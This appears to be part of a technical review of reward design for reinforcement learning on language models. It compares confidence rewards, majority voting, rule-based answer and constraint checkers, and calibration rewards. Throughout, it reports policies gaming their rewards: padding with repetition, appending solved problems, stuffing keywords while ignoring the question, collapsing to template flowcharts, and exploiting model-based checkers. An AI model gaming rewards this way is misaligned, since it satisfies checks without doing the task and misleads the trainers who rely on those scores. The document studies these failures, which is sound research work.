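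## The case for rewarding the model's own confidence, and why it breaks down

Unlike the likelihood rewards in the previous section, a confidence reward needs only the prompt, with no stored answer. However, it works only if a model is more often right when it is more confident.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model is often more confident when its answer is correct. Language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar questions, and researchers had already used confidence to pick the best of several answers to one question. If confidence does track correctness, it can replace labels in subjects where nobody has written answers or unit tests, and it might still work on problems too hard for people to mark. Confidence can also be measured at every token, including those in the reasoning. It differs even between attempts that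 all fail, so a model trained with GRPO can still learn from them.

### Gains without labels

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, is ordinary GRPO with a confidence score called self-certainty in place of the correctness reward. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on the 7,500 MATH training problems, without the answers, and compared them with models trained on the same problems with a correctness reward. The tests included GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems; LiveCodeBench, where the model writes programs that must pass unit tests; and CRUXEval-O, where it predicts the output of a short program. Scores are percentages.

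| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correctness | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| Correctness | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| Self-certainty | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 |

On mathematics, self-certainty came close to the correctness reward with the smaller model and matched or beat it with the larger one. More surprisingly, Zhao and colleagues report that it transfers better to code. After training only on mathematics with self-certainty, the smaller model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the correctness reward lowered it slightly. They attribute this to self-certainty covering the whole output and not just the final answer.

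The evidence that self-certainty transfers better is mixed. Its advantage on LiveCodeBench disappeared at 7 billion parameters, and at 14 billion the scores were 30.0% for self-certainty and 29.6% for correctness. Even the smaller model gained only with a KL penalty, and without one it scored 8.1%, below its untrained score. The advantage on CRUXEval-O held for all three Qwen sizes and for a Llama model, but not for OLMo 2, where both rewards lowered the score by about 2 points.

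Some of the improvement is in presentation. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored below the 3-billion one on three of the four tests, which can hardly reflect its ability. Zhao and colleagues noticed that it would solve the problem and then start on an unrelated one. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, responded to chat-style prompts with so much repetitive nonsense that it scored 0.2% on GSM8K. Self-certainty training raised its score to 71.1%, compared with 74.7% for correctness training. In a separate run on programming problems, the outputs first became valid Python and only later began to include reasoning before the code.

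Still, confidence carries useful information. When the researchers gave the 3-billion-parameter model random rewards instead, its performance fell sharply. The model also learned faster at first from self-certainty than from the correctness reward, reaching 61.8% on MATH after ten updates, compared with 59.6%.

### Four measures of confidence

Researchers have measured confidence in several ways. Let $p_t(v)$ be the policy's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, $y_t$ the token it generated, $T$ the output length and $V$ the vocabulary size.

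| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\frac{1}{V}\log\frac{1}{V\,p_t(v)}$ |
| Negative token entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log p_t(y_t)$ |
| Whole-sequence probability | $\prod_{t}p_t(y_t)$ |

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the second of these formulas as its only reward. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) uses no reward and instead minimises entropy directly as a training loss, so it doesn't need to estimate advantages. This simpler approach may have a drawback, because when Zhao and colleagues tried maximising self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

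Token entropy and average log-probability are closely related. If the policy draws its next token from $p_t$, the expected value of $\log p_t(y_t)$ is the negative entropy at that position. Both rewards therefore favour text in which the next token is predictable.

Self-certainty is less direct. It gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, so it mostly measures how low the probabilities of the alternatives are. In a vocabulary of only four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. With probabilities of 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 and 0.001, the entropy rises to 0.71 because two tokens are equally likely, but self-certainty also rises, to 2.42, because the other two tokens are less likely than before. A policy can therefore receive a high self-certainty reward while more than one next token is still likely. This may be why the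 measure is slower to push a model into repetition.

### Brevity and padding

Whole-sequence probability favours short outputs, just as it favoured short reference answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and forty have 0.015. Taking the logarithm doesn't help, because it leaves the order of the outputs unchanged.

Dividing by length removes that bias but rewards padding with predictable tokens. Forty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have an average log-probability of −0.105. If the policy adds 60 repeated tokens at 0.99 each, the average rises to −0.048, although the answer is no better. Whole-sequence probability penalises the same padding, falling from 0.015 to 0.008. This is why Loop had the highest average log-probability of the three outputs in the pens example.

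Repetition makes especially good padding because, as Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* explains, each copy of a phrase makes the next copy more likely, until the probability of every token in it approaches 1. At that point even random sampling rarely breaks the loop. Loops can also be common before any confidence training. In an early version of one of the company's small reasoning models, 10.2% of outputs on hard mathematics and programming prompts contained them. A confidence reward can therefore reinforce repetition that the policy already produces.

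Zhao and colleagues tested these biases one at a time:

- **Total log-probability**, on the 3-billion-parameter model, made outputs shrink quickly, and accuracy fell with them.
- **Average log-probability**, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, made outputs too long and training unstable.
- **Token entropy**, on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, ended after a few updates with the model writing a single repeated character, whatever the prompt.

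The researchers chose that last model for the test because it was already prone to repetition. Entropy training did less damage to the 3-billion-parameter model. Over two passes through the data, accuracy peaked at about the same level as with self-certainty, then declined steadily while outputs grew longer.

Models can also learn to exploit a self-certainty reward. In one experiment, a frozen copy of the starting model computed the scores. By about the hundredth update, the policy had learned to raise its average score by appending a second, already-solved problem to its answer. Output length rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. Computing the score from the current policy prevented this in these experiments.

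### Why the first guess wins

A more general explanation comes from He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They prove a theorem about majority voting, a simpler reward that also needs no labels. The policy answers one question several times, and each output that gives the most common answer earns 1. The others earn 0. The proof has four steps:

1. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives its most common answer. A full round of training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$.
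2. The next round starts from the changed policy and rewards the same answer, so the odds grow again. With $\beta = 0.5$, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.83, then 0.97, then 0.996.
3. A real update covers only part of this distance. As long as each one covers at least some fixed fraction, the combined probability of all other answers still shrinks geometrically towards zero.
4. In the limit, the policy always gives the answer that was most common at the start, right or wrong. Outputs that lead to that answer keep their original proportions relative to one another.

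The theorem assumes that the most common answer never changes and that every update makes progress. To check this, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 outputs per update. The most common answer stayed the same throughout each run, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 updates.

The proof also defines the KL penalty relative to the latest policy. If the penalty were relative to the original model instead, the process would stop at the first value, 0.83 in this example. That would offer little protection, because penalties are usually much weaker. With a penalty of 0.005, the value used in Intuitor's main experiments, the limit for this reward would be almost 1.

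He and colleagues only sketch a proof for confidence rewards. It assumes that the more probable of two outputs always gets a higher reward. This holds when the reward is whole-sequence probability, but not when it is average log-probability. In the pens example, Bare is the more probable output overall, but Loop has the higher average log-probability. The researchers exclude self-certainty from the argument and rely on experiments for it instead. The theorem is therefore a good guide to how confidence training begins, but it doesn't cover most of the rewards that people use.

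The proof also explains improvement better than collapse. A policy that always gave the original model's most common answer would score as well as a majority vote of that model, which is usually better than a single attempt. The proof doesn't explain why accuracy would fall below its starting point, which would require the most common answers to change during training, or updates for one problem to damage the policy's behaviour on others.

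### The rise and the fall

On larger training sets, rewarding the model's own confidence seems to help at first and then hurt. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority voting as the reward, and tested it on AIME and the easier AMC. At first the model matched or beat one trained with correct answers. Later, its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising.

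In tests of five different rewards, nearly every setting of the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of outputs per problem led to decline. Changing these settings mostly affected when the decline began. The most stable combination still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, roughly four passes through the data.

How the model collapsed depended on the reward formula. Whole-sequence probability led to very short outputs, and token entropy and average log-probability led to repetition, as the arithmetic above suggests. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting declined most slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. This helps reconcile Intuitor's good results with the later failures, because its main results for the 3-billion-parameter model come from early in training. One pass through MATH at 128 problems per update takes fewer than 60 updates.

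In experiments on single problems, training during the rise mostly amplified what the model already preferred. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases the model's greedy answer to that problem stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became surer of it. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. A later section discusses whether correctness rewards do the same.

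On other problems the effect was less predictable. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the model's most confident answer was usually wrong and trained on each separately. Two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right every time. Making a model more confident can help on problems where its most confident answer is right, even if the training reinforces a wrong answer to the training problem.

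### Small training sets

He et al. expected smaller training sets to be safer because the damage comes from changing the policy as a whole. They trained with majority voting on between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 updates each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. The KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

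The researchers suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, while thousands of problems force a broader change. Training on a set of 32 problems improved scores on AIME and AMC even though nearly all the majority answers were wrong. This makes confidence training a plausible way to adapt a model to a few unlabelled questions. When the researchers trained on AMC's 40 problems, accuracy rose on both AMC and AIME without a collapse.

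He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the update at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the true ones. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, it ranged from 14 to 195 updates. Models that collapsed later gained more on AIME when trained with correct answers. The step predicted those gains better than the gap between pass@1 and pass@256 did, and measuring it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

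Seven models from three families are a small sample, and differences between the families could produce much of the correlation. The measure also requires correct answers, although He and colleagues say it doesn't. Training uses none, but their definition of collapse requires comparing the rewards with the correct answers to see when it has happened.

### Shorter programs and lost reasoning

Code is a harder test of the advocates' case. Two correct programs can look different, so majority voting is difficult, and confidence would be especially valuable where good unit tests are missing. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four confidence rewards on 6,753 programming problems: self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. The team included Xuandong Zhao and Dawn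 Song, who had worked on Intuitor. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and already wrote long chains of thought.

Confidence helped briefly. Token entropy reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 updates, above the 15.4% that the correctness reward reached after 100. After that, all four confidence rewards levelled off or declined. Self-certainty, the sturdiest of the confidence rewards in He and colleagues' mathematics experiments, fell furthest, to 9.3% after 200 updates. The outputs had changed a great deal by the hundredth update:

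| Measure | Near the start | Confidence rewards | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |

The drop in length is possible even though all four rewards are averages, which favour padding, because a policy can raise an average by removing unpredictable tokens as well as by adding predictable ones. Suppose an output has 7,000 tokens of reasoning with an average log-probability of −0.5, followed by 300 tokens of code at −0.05. The overall average is −0.48, and deleting the reasoning raises it to −0.05. Reasoning contains many points where the text could continue in several ways, so a confidence reward may penalise it.

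The runs could also switch from one kind of collapse to the other. When three of the four continued to between 150 and 170 updates, their outputs grew to around 8,000 tokens, close to the 8,192 limit, and entropy fell almost to zero. Outputs stayed short with 8 or 12 samples per prompt instead of 16. A KL penalty changed or slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. With token entropy, for example, the penalty led to outputs of about 1,000 tokens instead of 8,000, but final accuracy was 12.7% with it and 13.9% without.

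Jin and colleagues also examined the method's assumption that confidence tracks correctness. After self-certainty training, the model was more confident in both its right and its wrong programs, and its confidence levels for the two groups overlapped more than they did after correctness training. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH500, where Intuitor separated right from wrong answers better than correctness training did. The difference may come from the subject, the model or the length of training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a larger fall in entropy goes with worse calibration (a poorer match between confidence and accuracy), even under checkable rewards, which would fit a loss of separation. It also finds that accuracy can improve without a fall in entropy, so better reasoning doesn't require lower uncertainty.

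One compromise is to reward confidence first and correct answers later. On mathematics, Zhao and colleagues found that one pass rewarding self-certainty followed by one rewarding correct answers reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes rewarding correct answers. On code, Jin and colleagues found no such gain. Switching to the correctness reward after 50 updates gave 15.1% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as using it from the start. Switching after 105 updates gave only 12.0%, and the 40 further updates did not restore what the model had lost. Starting with confidence could still reduce the number of tests that need to be run, if the trainer stops that phase in time.

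A smaller training set delayed the decline on code but did not prevent it. Jin and colleagues trained the same model directly on LiveCodeBench's 279 problems without using the unit tests. Outputs began to shrink sharply after about 70 updates, and the share of correct programs fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty but stayed near 14% with token entropy. The size of this set is between the 128 problems that were safe in He and colleagues' experiments and the 512 that were not, so the two results are compatible, but they don't show that there is a safe size for code.

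### A gradient in place of a probability

Advocates can reply that these failures come from poor measures of confidence. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, propose a different one, VIGOR. For each output, the trainer calculates how strongly one step of ordinary fine-tuning on that text would pull on the policy's parameters. A small pull suggests that the output already fits the policy well. The score is

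$$S = -\sqrt{T}\,\left\lVert \nabla_\theta\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)\right)\right\rVert$$

The term in brackets is the negative average log-probability. The trainer measures the size of this term's gradient but does not apply the gradient to the model. GRPO then uses the ranking of the scores within each group of outputs.

Without the factor $\sqrt{T}$, this reward would also favour longer outputs. The gradients of individual tokens partly cancel in a long output, so the size of their average falls from about 180 for outputs of 250 tokens to about 90 for outputs of 1,000. Multiplying by $\sqrt{T}$ brings both to roughly 2,850. When the researchers removed the correction, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote ever longer text and its GSM8K score fell to 0.08%, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost only about a point.

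With the correction, the ranking does contain information about correctness. After ten updates on MATH, the top-ranked of eight outputs was right 70.5% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 52.7%. After twenty updates, the figures were 72.3% and 63.4%. Wen and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to the model's overall improvement, but it also means the reward had become less informative about which outputs were right.

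The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on three mathematics tests after training with VIGOR, 66.5% with Intuitor and 67.1% with the correctness reward. On two code tests, it averaged 40.4%, 38.5% and 31.5% respectively. The correctness-trained model scored only 7.4% on LiveCodeBench. Zhao and colleagues reported 20.0% for the same base model and training problems, so its weak code result may be due more to the settings than to the reward. When the training problems were about programming, Intuitor scored slightly higher on code than VIGOR (25.4% against 23.6%).

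The best evidence for VIGOR is its stability. Over 198 updates, three times as many as in the main comparison, Intuitor's accuracy eventually declined and its outputs grew longer, while VIGOR's accuracy held up and its outputs stayed much shorter. But the most stable run in experiments by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 updates before it collapsed, so 198 updates are too few to rule out a later decline.

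VIGOR also failed to reduce repetition. Its outputs repeated three-word sequences about as often as Intuitor's and more often than those of the model trained with correct answers. Its score on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 47.2% to 43.1%, about as much as with the other two rewards. Wen and colleagues say that its effect on open-ended writing is unknown and acknowledge that a policy might learn to exploit this reward too. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of rewards that work without human supervision, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. VIGOR corrects the length bias, but like the other confidence rewards, it takes all its evidence from the policy.

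## The case for rules and answer checkers

Unlike a confidence reward, a rule-based reward depends on something the policy doesn't control, such as a stored answer, the result of running a program or a word count. Advocates add that a short program takes very little compute and always gives the same output the same score. A confident tone may raise the score a grading model gives, but it doesn't affect a program that checks whether two numbers are equal.

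DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made this kind of training famous, used no reward models for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that policies learn to exploit such models during long training, and that retraining the reward models takes a lot of compute.

### How a program marks an output

The earlier question about 12 pens could include an instruction to put the final amount in a box. An answer checker would then find the box, strip the pound sign and any spaces, turn the rest into a number and compare it with the stored answer, 8. "Eight pounds" would probably fail, and whether "8.00" or "16/2" passes would depend on how well the program handles decimals and fractions.

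Suppose a coding prompt asks for a function that prices any number of packs. The checker runs the function on 3 pens and on 12 pens and expects 2 and 8. If the prompt shows those two examples, a function that only looks up their answers also passes, although it can't price 30 pens. Tests that the prompt doesn't show would catch such a function.

A format check searches the text for required markers. DeepSeek's version checked for tags around the reasoning but did not check the text between them. Checking a written constraint can be just as simple. For "use at most 40 words", the program splits the output at the spaces and counts the pieces. Bare and Loop both pass this check, and an empty output would too.

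### Gains in mathematics and code

The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 2025. Guo and colleagues trained a pretrained model with GRPO for 10,400 updates, without supervised fine-tuning first. The reward was the sum of an accuracy check and a format check, weighted equally. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7%. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, the model reached the 80th percentile. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, and it began to check its own steps and try alternative approaches, although the reward did not score either habit directly.

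Some of that rise may come from the base model learning to present its answers. The later DeepSeek-R1 offers a cleaner comparison, because the team fine-tuned it on thousands of worked examples before running a stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. That stage improved the skills that its programs checked, raising the model's AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0% and its LiveCodeBench score from 57.5% to 63.5%. It did little for instruction following. The model's score on IFEval, which tests written constraints such as word limits, rose only from 71.7% to 72.0%.

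Newer models still improve when trained with these rewards. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, already instruction-tuned, on mathematics for about 120 updates. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. A separate run of about 90 updates on programming problems raised its score on one version of LiveCodeBench from 22.8% to 32.0%.

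DeepSeek-R1-Zero also showed that checking answers does not ensure readable reasoning. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. For DeepSeek-R1, the team added a rule that rewarded the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. This made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. A rule could therefore reward a crude measure of readability, but someone had to notice the problem before writing it.

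### Written constraints

IFEval covers 25 kinds of constraint, and some models with only 2 billion parameters score above 80% on it. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on those 25 kinds. Their paper, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), introduces IFBench, a test with 300 prompts and 58 other kinds of constraint, such as keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time scored below 50% on it.

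The training prompts used the constraints from IFEval and 29 new kinds, each checked by a short Python function. A prompt could include several constraints, and the reward added up those the output satisfied. This training raised the IFEval score of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained with DPO, from 81.1% to 92.2%, and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. No IFBench constraint appeared in training, so the IFBench gain is good evidence that the skill transfers to unfamiliar constraints.

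The transfer was uneven. Scores on IFBench's constraints about individual words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, while scores on its counting constraints rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%. Variety in the training prompts helped. When they asked for limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test asked for 1 to 20, the model did worse than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test's worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better.

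The same checks can also build preference pairs for DPO, but this worked less well. From the same starting model and prompts, GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7%. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, a gap of about four prompts. Each pair needs one output that satisfies every constraint, and the best of the five models that wrote the candidates produced one only 26% of the time, mostly on easy prompts. Reinforcement learning can give partial credit, such as for satisfying two constraints out of five. It can also reinforce correct outputs that a model already produces some of the time. *VerIF* (2025) found that two models' success rates on IFEval were more than 20% higher when they had 64 attempts instead of one.

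### The letter of the request

One of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The response must also include at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, five uses of the word "interview" and a few other keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold and gave no price. A program checked only the response's form, so the model lost no reward by leaving the question unanswered.

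To find out how common this was, the researchers removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 grade how well each output answered the rest of the prompt. The original model scored higher than the trained one on both tests. This comparison overstates the damage somewhat, because a judge that isn't shown a strange constraint will mark down an output for obeying it. But the trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, whose prompts don't have such constraints, also fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

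All outputs that pass a rule earn the same reward, so a clear explanation earns no more than a garbled one. Over-serving a constraint is the extreme case of this limit. An answer checker also rewards a right answer reached through a mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that this is a checker error only if the aim is valid reasoning rather than just the right answer.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a reward model. If an output received any reward from the rules, its reward rose by 1 when the reward model scored it above a threshold and fell by 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, close to where it started. However, IFEval reached only 86.1%, and IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, reached only 30%, a gain of less than 5 points instead of 19. The researchers call the combination a good balance, which is fair for IFEval but overstates the IFBench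 result.

### No credit for doubt

A right-or-wrong reward also encourages guessing. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, a policy receives an average reward of 0.1 for giving it and 0 for responding "I don't know". A lucky guess also receives the same reward as a well-supported answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the policy to state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

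$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for poor forecasts. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the policy gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence of $p$, and that reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09, so the policy still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

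Not every penalty has this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct and honestly states 50% confidence would earn an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn a higher reward of 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs before training. To measure expected calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a perfect score is zero. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

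| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Other accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone reduced calibration error on HotpotQA and increased it elsewhere. In both cases, the trained model's accuracy and calibration error add up to 1.00, as they would if it claimed to be certain of every answer. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The error on HotpotQA therefore fell because the model was right more often, not because it judged its own answers better.

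Whether training makes overconfidence worse depends on how one measures it. When Ma and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B's confidence from its token probabilities, correctness training lowered the overall calibration error from 0.311 to 0.248 but raised a measure of overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. The second measure exceeds the first, which is impossible under the paper's formula, so the researchers probably averaged it over the overconfident answers alone. If so, training made the model overconfident less often but by a wider margin. When the model stated its confidence in words, both measures fell.

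Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that correctness training must end with all probability on a single output. This conclusion is too strong, since any mixture of correct outputs earns the same maximum reward. The reward therefore allows the policy to keep several correct outputs but doesn't encourage it.

Their results for the Brier reward are less favourable than Damani and colleagues'. When both models had to state their confidence, the Brier-trained model scored 32.8% on AIME 2024 and the correctness-trained model scored 40.0%. Their averages over all five mathematics benchmarks were closer, at 56.5% and 57.4%, so most of the loss came from the two small AIME sets. Their own method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and applies each reward only to the corresponding tokens. The target for the confidence combines the output's correctness with the success rate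 of its group. This method reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128, which is about as accurate as ordinary correctness training and much better calibrated.

Other reward designs can still go wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that some rewards favour overstating confidence and others favour understating it, and that models trained with them tend to err in the same direction. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence tends to collapse to a handful of values, which limits how finely a user could rank answers by it.

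### Broader checks and partial credit

Defenders of rules can reply that most of these failures come from checking too little. More tests would catch the function that looks up its answers, and a check on the flower shop's price would have exposed the list of keywords. Partial credit would help where few outputs pass every check.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, put this to an unusually thorough test. Their models turn a written description of a business process into a flowchart in a standard notation. A program scores each flowchart on three qualities, each from 0 to 1:

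- **Syntactic quality** is the average of 16 rules of the notation. For example, the chart needs a start and an end, and every branch must join up again.
- **Pragmatic quality** is meant to capture how easy the chart is to understand. It averages 15 measures of size and complexity, each converted by fixed thresholds into a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.
- **Semantic quality** averages seven measures of similarity to a reference flowchart. They compare the labels, the shape of the graph and the order of the activities.

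The reward is a weighted average of the three, and an invalid flowchart earns −1. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on example flowcharts, then trained them with equal weights or with three-fifths of the weight on one quality. They tested each model on 105 descriptions and averaged the scores over its valid outputs:

| Reward | Syntactic: Llama | Qwen | Pragmatic: Llama | Qwen | Semantic: Llama | Qwen | Valid: Llama | Qwen |
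|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 0.824 | 0.869 | 0.794 | 0.807 | 0.561 | 0.595 | 36 | 78 |
| Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.888 | 0.934 | 0.923 | 0.594 | 0.567 | 102 | 101 |
| Mostly syntactic | 0.662 | 0.881 | 0.884 | 0.930 | 0.551 | 0.585 | 82 | 99 |
| Mostly pragmatic | 0.871 | 0.812 | 0.813 | 0.946 | 0.593 | 0.592 | 82 | 102 |
| Mostly semantic | 0.801 | 0.816 | 0.822 | 0.962 | 0.564 | 0.548 | 38 | 92 |

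With equal weights, partial credit improved the form of the flowcharts. Both models produced more valid flowcharts, with higher syntactic and pragmatic scores. Semantic quality rose slightly for Llama and did not change significantly for Qwen.

Changing the weights had large effects, but mostly not the intended ones. Putting most of the weight on syntactic quality gave Llama its lowest syntactic score. Of the six attempts to emphasise one quality, only the attempt to emphasise pragmatic quality with Qwen clearly raised the intended score. Across the four sets of weights, Llama's syntactic score varied by 0.26, its pragmatic score by 0.12 and its semantic score by 0.04. Qwen's scores varied by 0.08, 0.04 and 0.04 respectively, so the claim that semantic quality is the hardest to change rests mainly on Llama's results.

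The way the program computes each quality explains much of this. A policy can raise its pragmatic score on any description by drawing a smaller chart, and it can follow the rules of the notation without representing the process correctly. Semantic quality requires matching one particular reference, so a valid flowchart that arranges the same process differently would score lower.

In another run, the researchers removed the penalty for invalid outputs, and Qwen converged on nearly the same small structure for every description. That structure satisfied about 12 of the 16 syntactic rules and scored 0.964 for pragmatic quality. Its semantic score of 0.547 was only 0.02 below that of the model trained with the penalty, so the similarity measures barely reflected that the charts had stopped adapting to the descriptions, and adding more checks of this sort would not have helped much.

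These are single training runs, so chance may account for some of the differences. The researchers ran the equal-weight reward twice, using two programs that compute the same number, and Llama's syntactic scores were 0.926 and 0.869. Qwen's semantic scores in the two runs differed by 0.017, about as much as most of the differences between weightings. Llama's collapse to 0.662 is too large to dismiss as chance, but the study can't show that weighting affects semantic quality.

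### When the checker is wrong

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong outputs that it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right outputs that it rejects. With $c = 1$ for an output that is really right and 0 otherwise, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r}] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, c$$

*Checking the Checkers* notes that subtracting the group's average reward leaves only the differences between answers, so the checker's mistakes only shrink the training signal. If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, right answers receive an average reward of 0.70 and wrong ones 0.05. The gap is 0.65, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, and training still favors right answers.

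That arithmetic assumes mistakes occur at random. A policy that finds a kind of wrong output that always passes will produce more of it, so $\rho^+$ grows during training. The flower-shop output and Qwen's repeated flowchart are both examples, and an answer parser that accepts a box containing several numbers would make another likely. The problem won't show up in the reward alone. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 updates while accuracy fell. One of his remedies is to make the rest of the reward depend on a correct answer.

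Rejecting right answers is the more common fault of rule-based checkers. It was the main reason *RLPR*'s rule-based checker did poorly on general questions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that this error becomes more frequent in mathematics as the policy gets stronger, so a rule-based checker may become less reliable as training improves the policy.

The usual remedy is to have a language model compare the output with the reference answer, so that "eight pounds" passes. This extends answer checking to subjects where the wording varies, and on fixed sets of outputs these models are more accurate than rules. But *From Accuracy to Robustness* also finds that policies exploit them more easily during training, which inflates the reward without improving the answers. The paper recommends a plain rule wherever it rarely accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones, and a combination of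 rule and model elsewhere. For instance, a trainer could accept whatever the rule accepts and send only the rejected answers to the model. The paper also recommends models that output a score over those that write out a verdict, because they were much harder to exploit.

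## The case for judges and preference models

Most requests to a language model have no single right answer. A short program can't tell whether a meal plan suits a family or whether a cover letter sounds sincere, and a reference answer is only one of many good replies. Advocates of LLM judges and reward models argue that another model can read the whole output and reward it for being relevant, clear and helpful. A judge told to rate helpfulness would probably have given a low score to the flower-shop response from the previous section, which satisfied the program without giving a price.

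A judge can also separate outputs that a rule scores equally. For example, a program that checks a word limit gives the same reward to eight cover letters that all stay under it, but a judge can rank them. Because a judge takes instructions in ordinary language, a doctor or a teacher can set the standard without writing code.

### Pairs, scores and checklists

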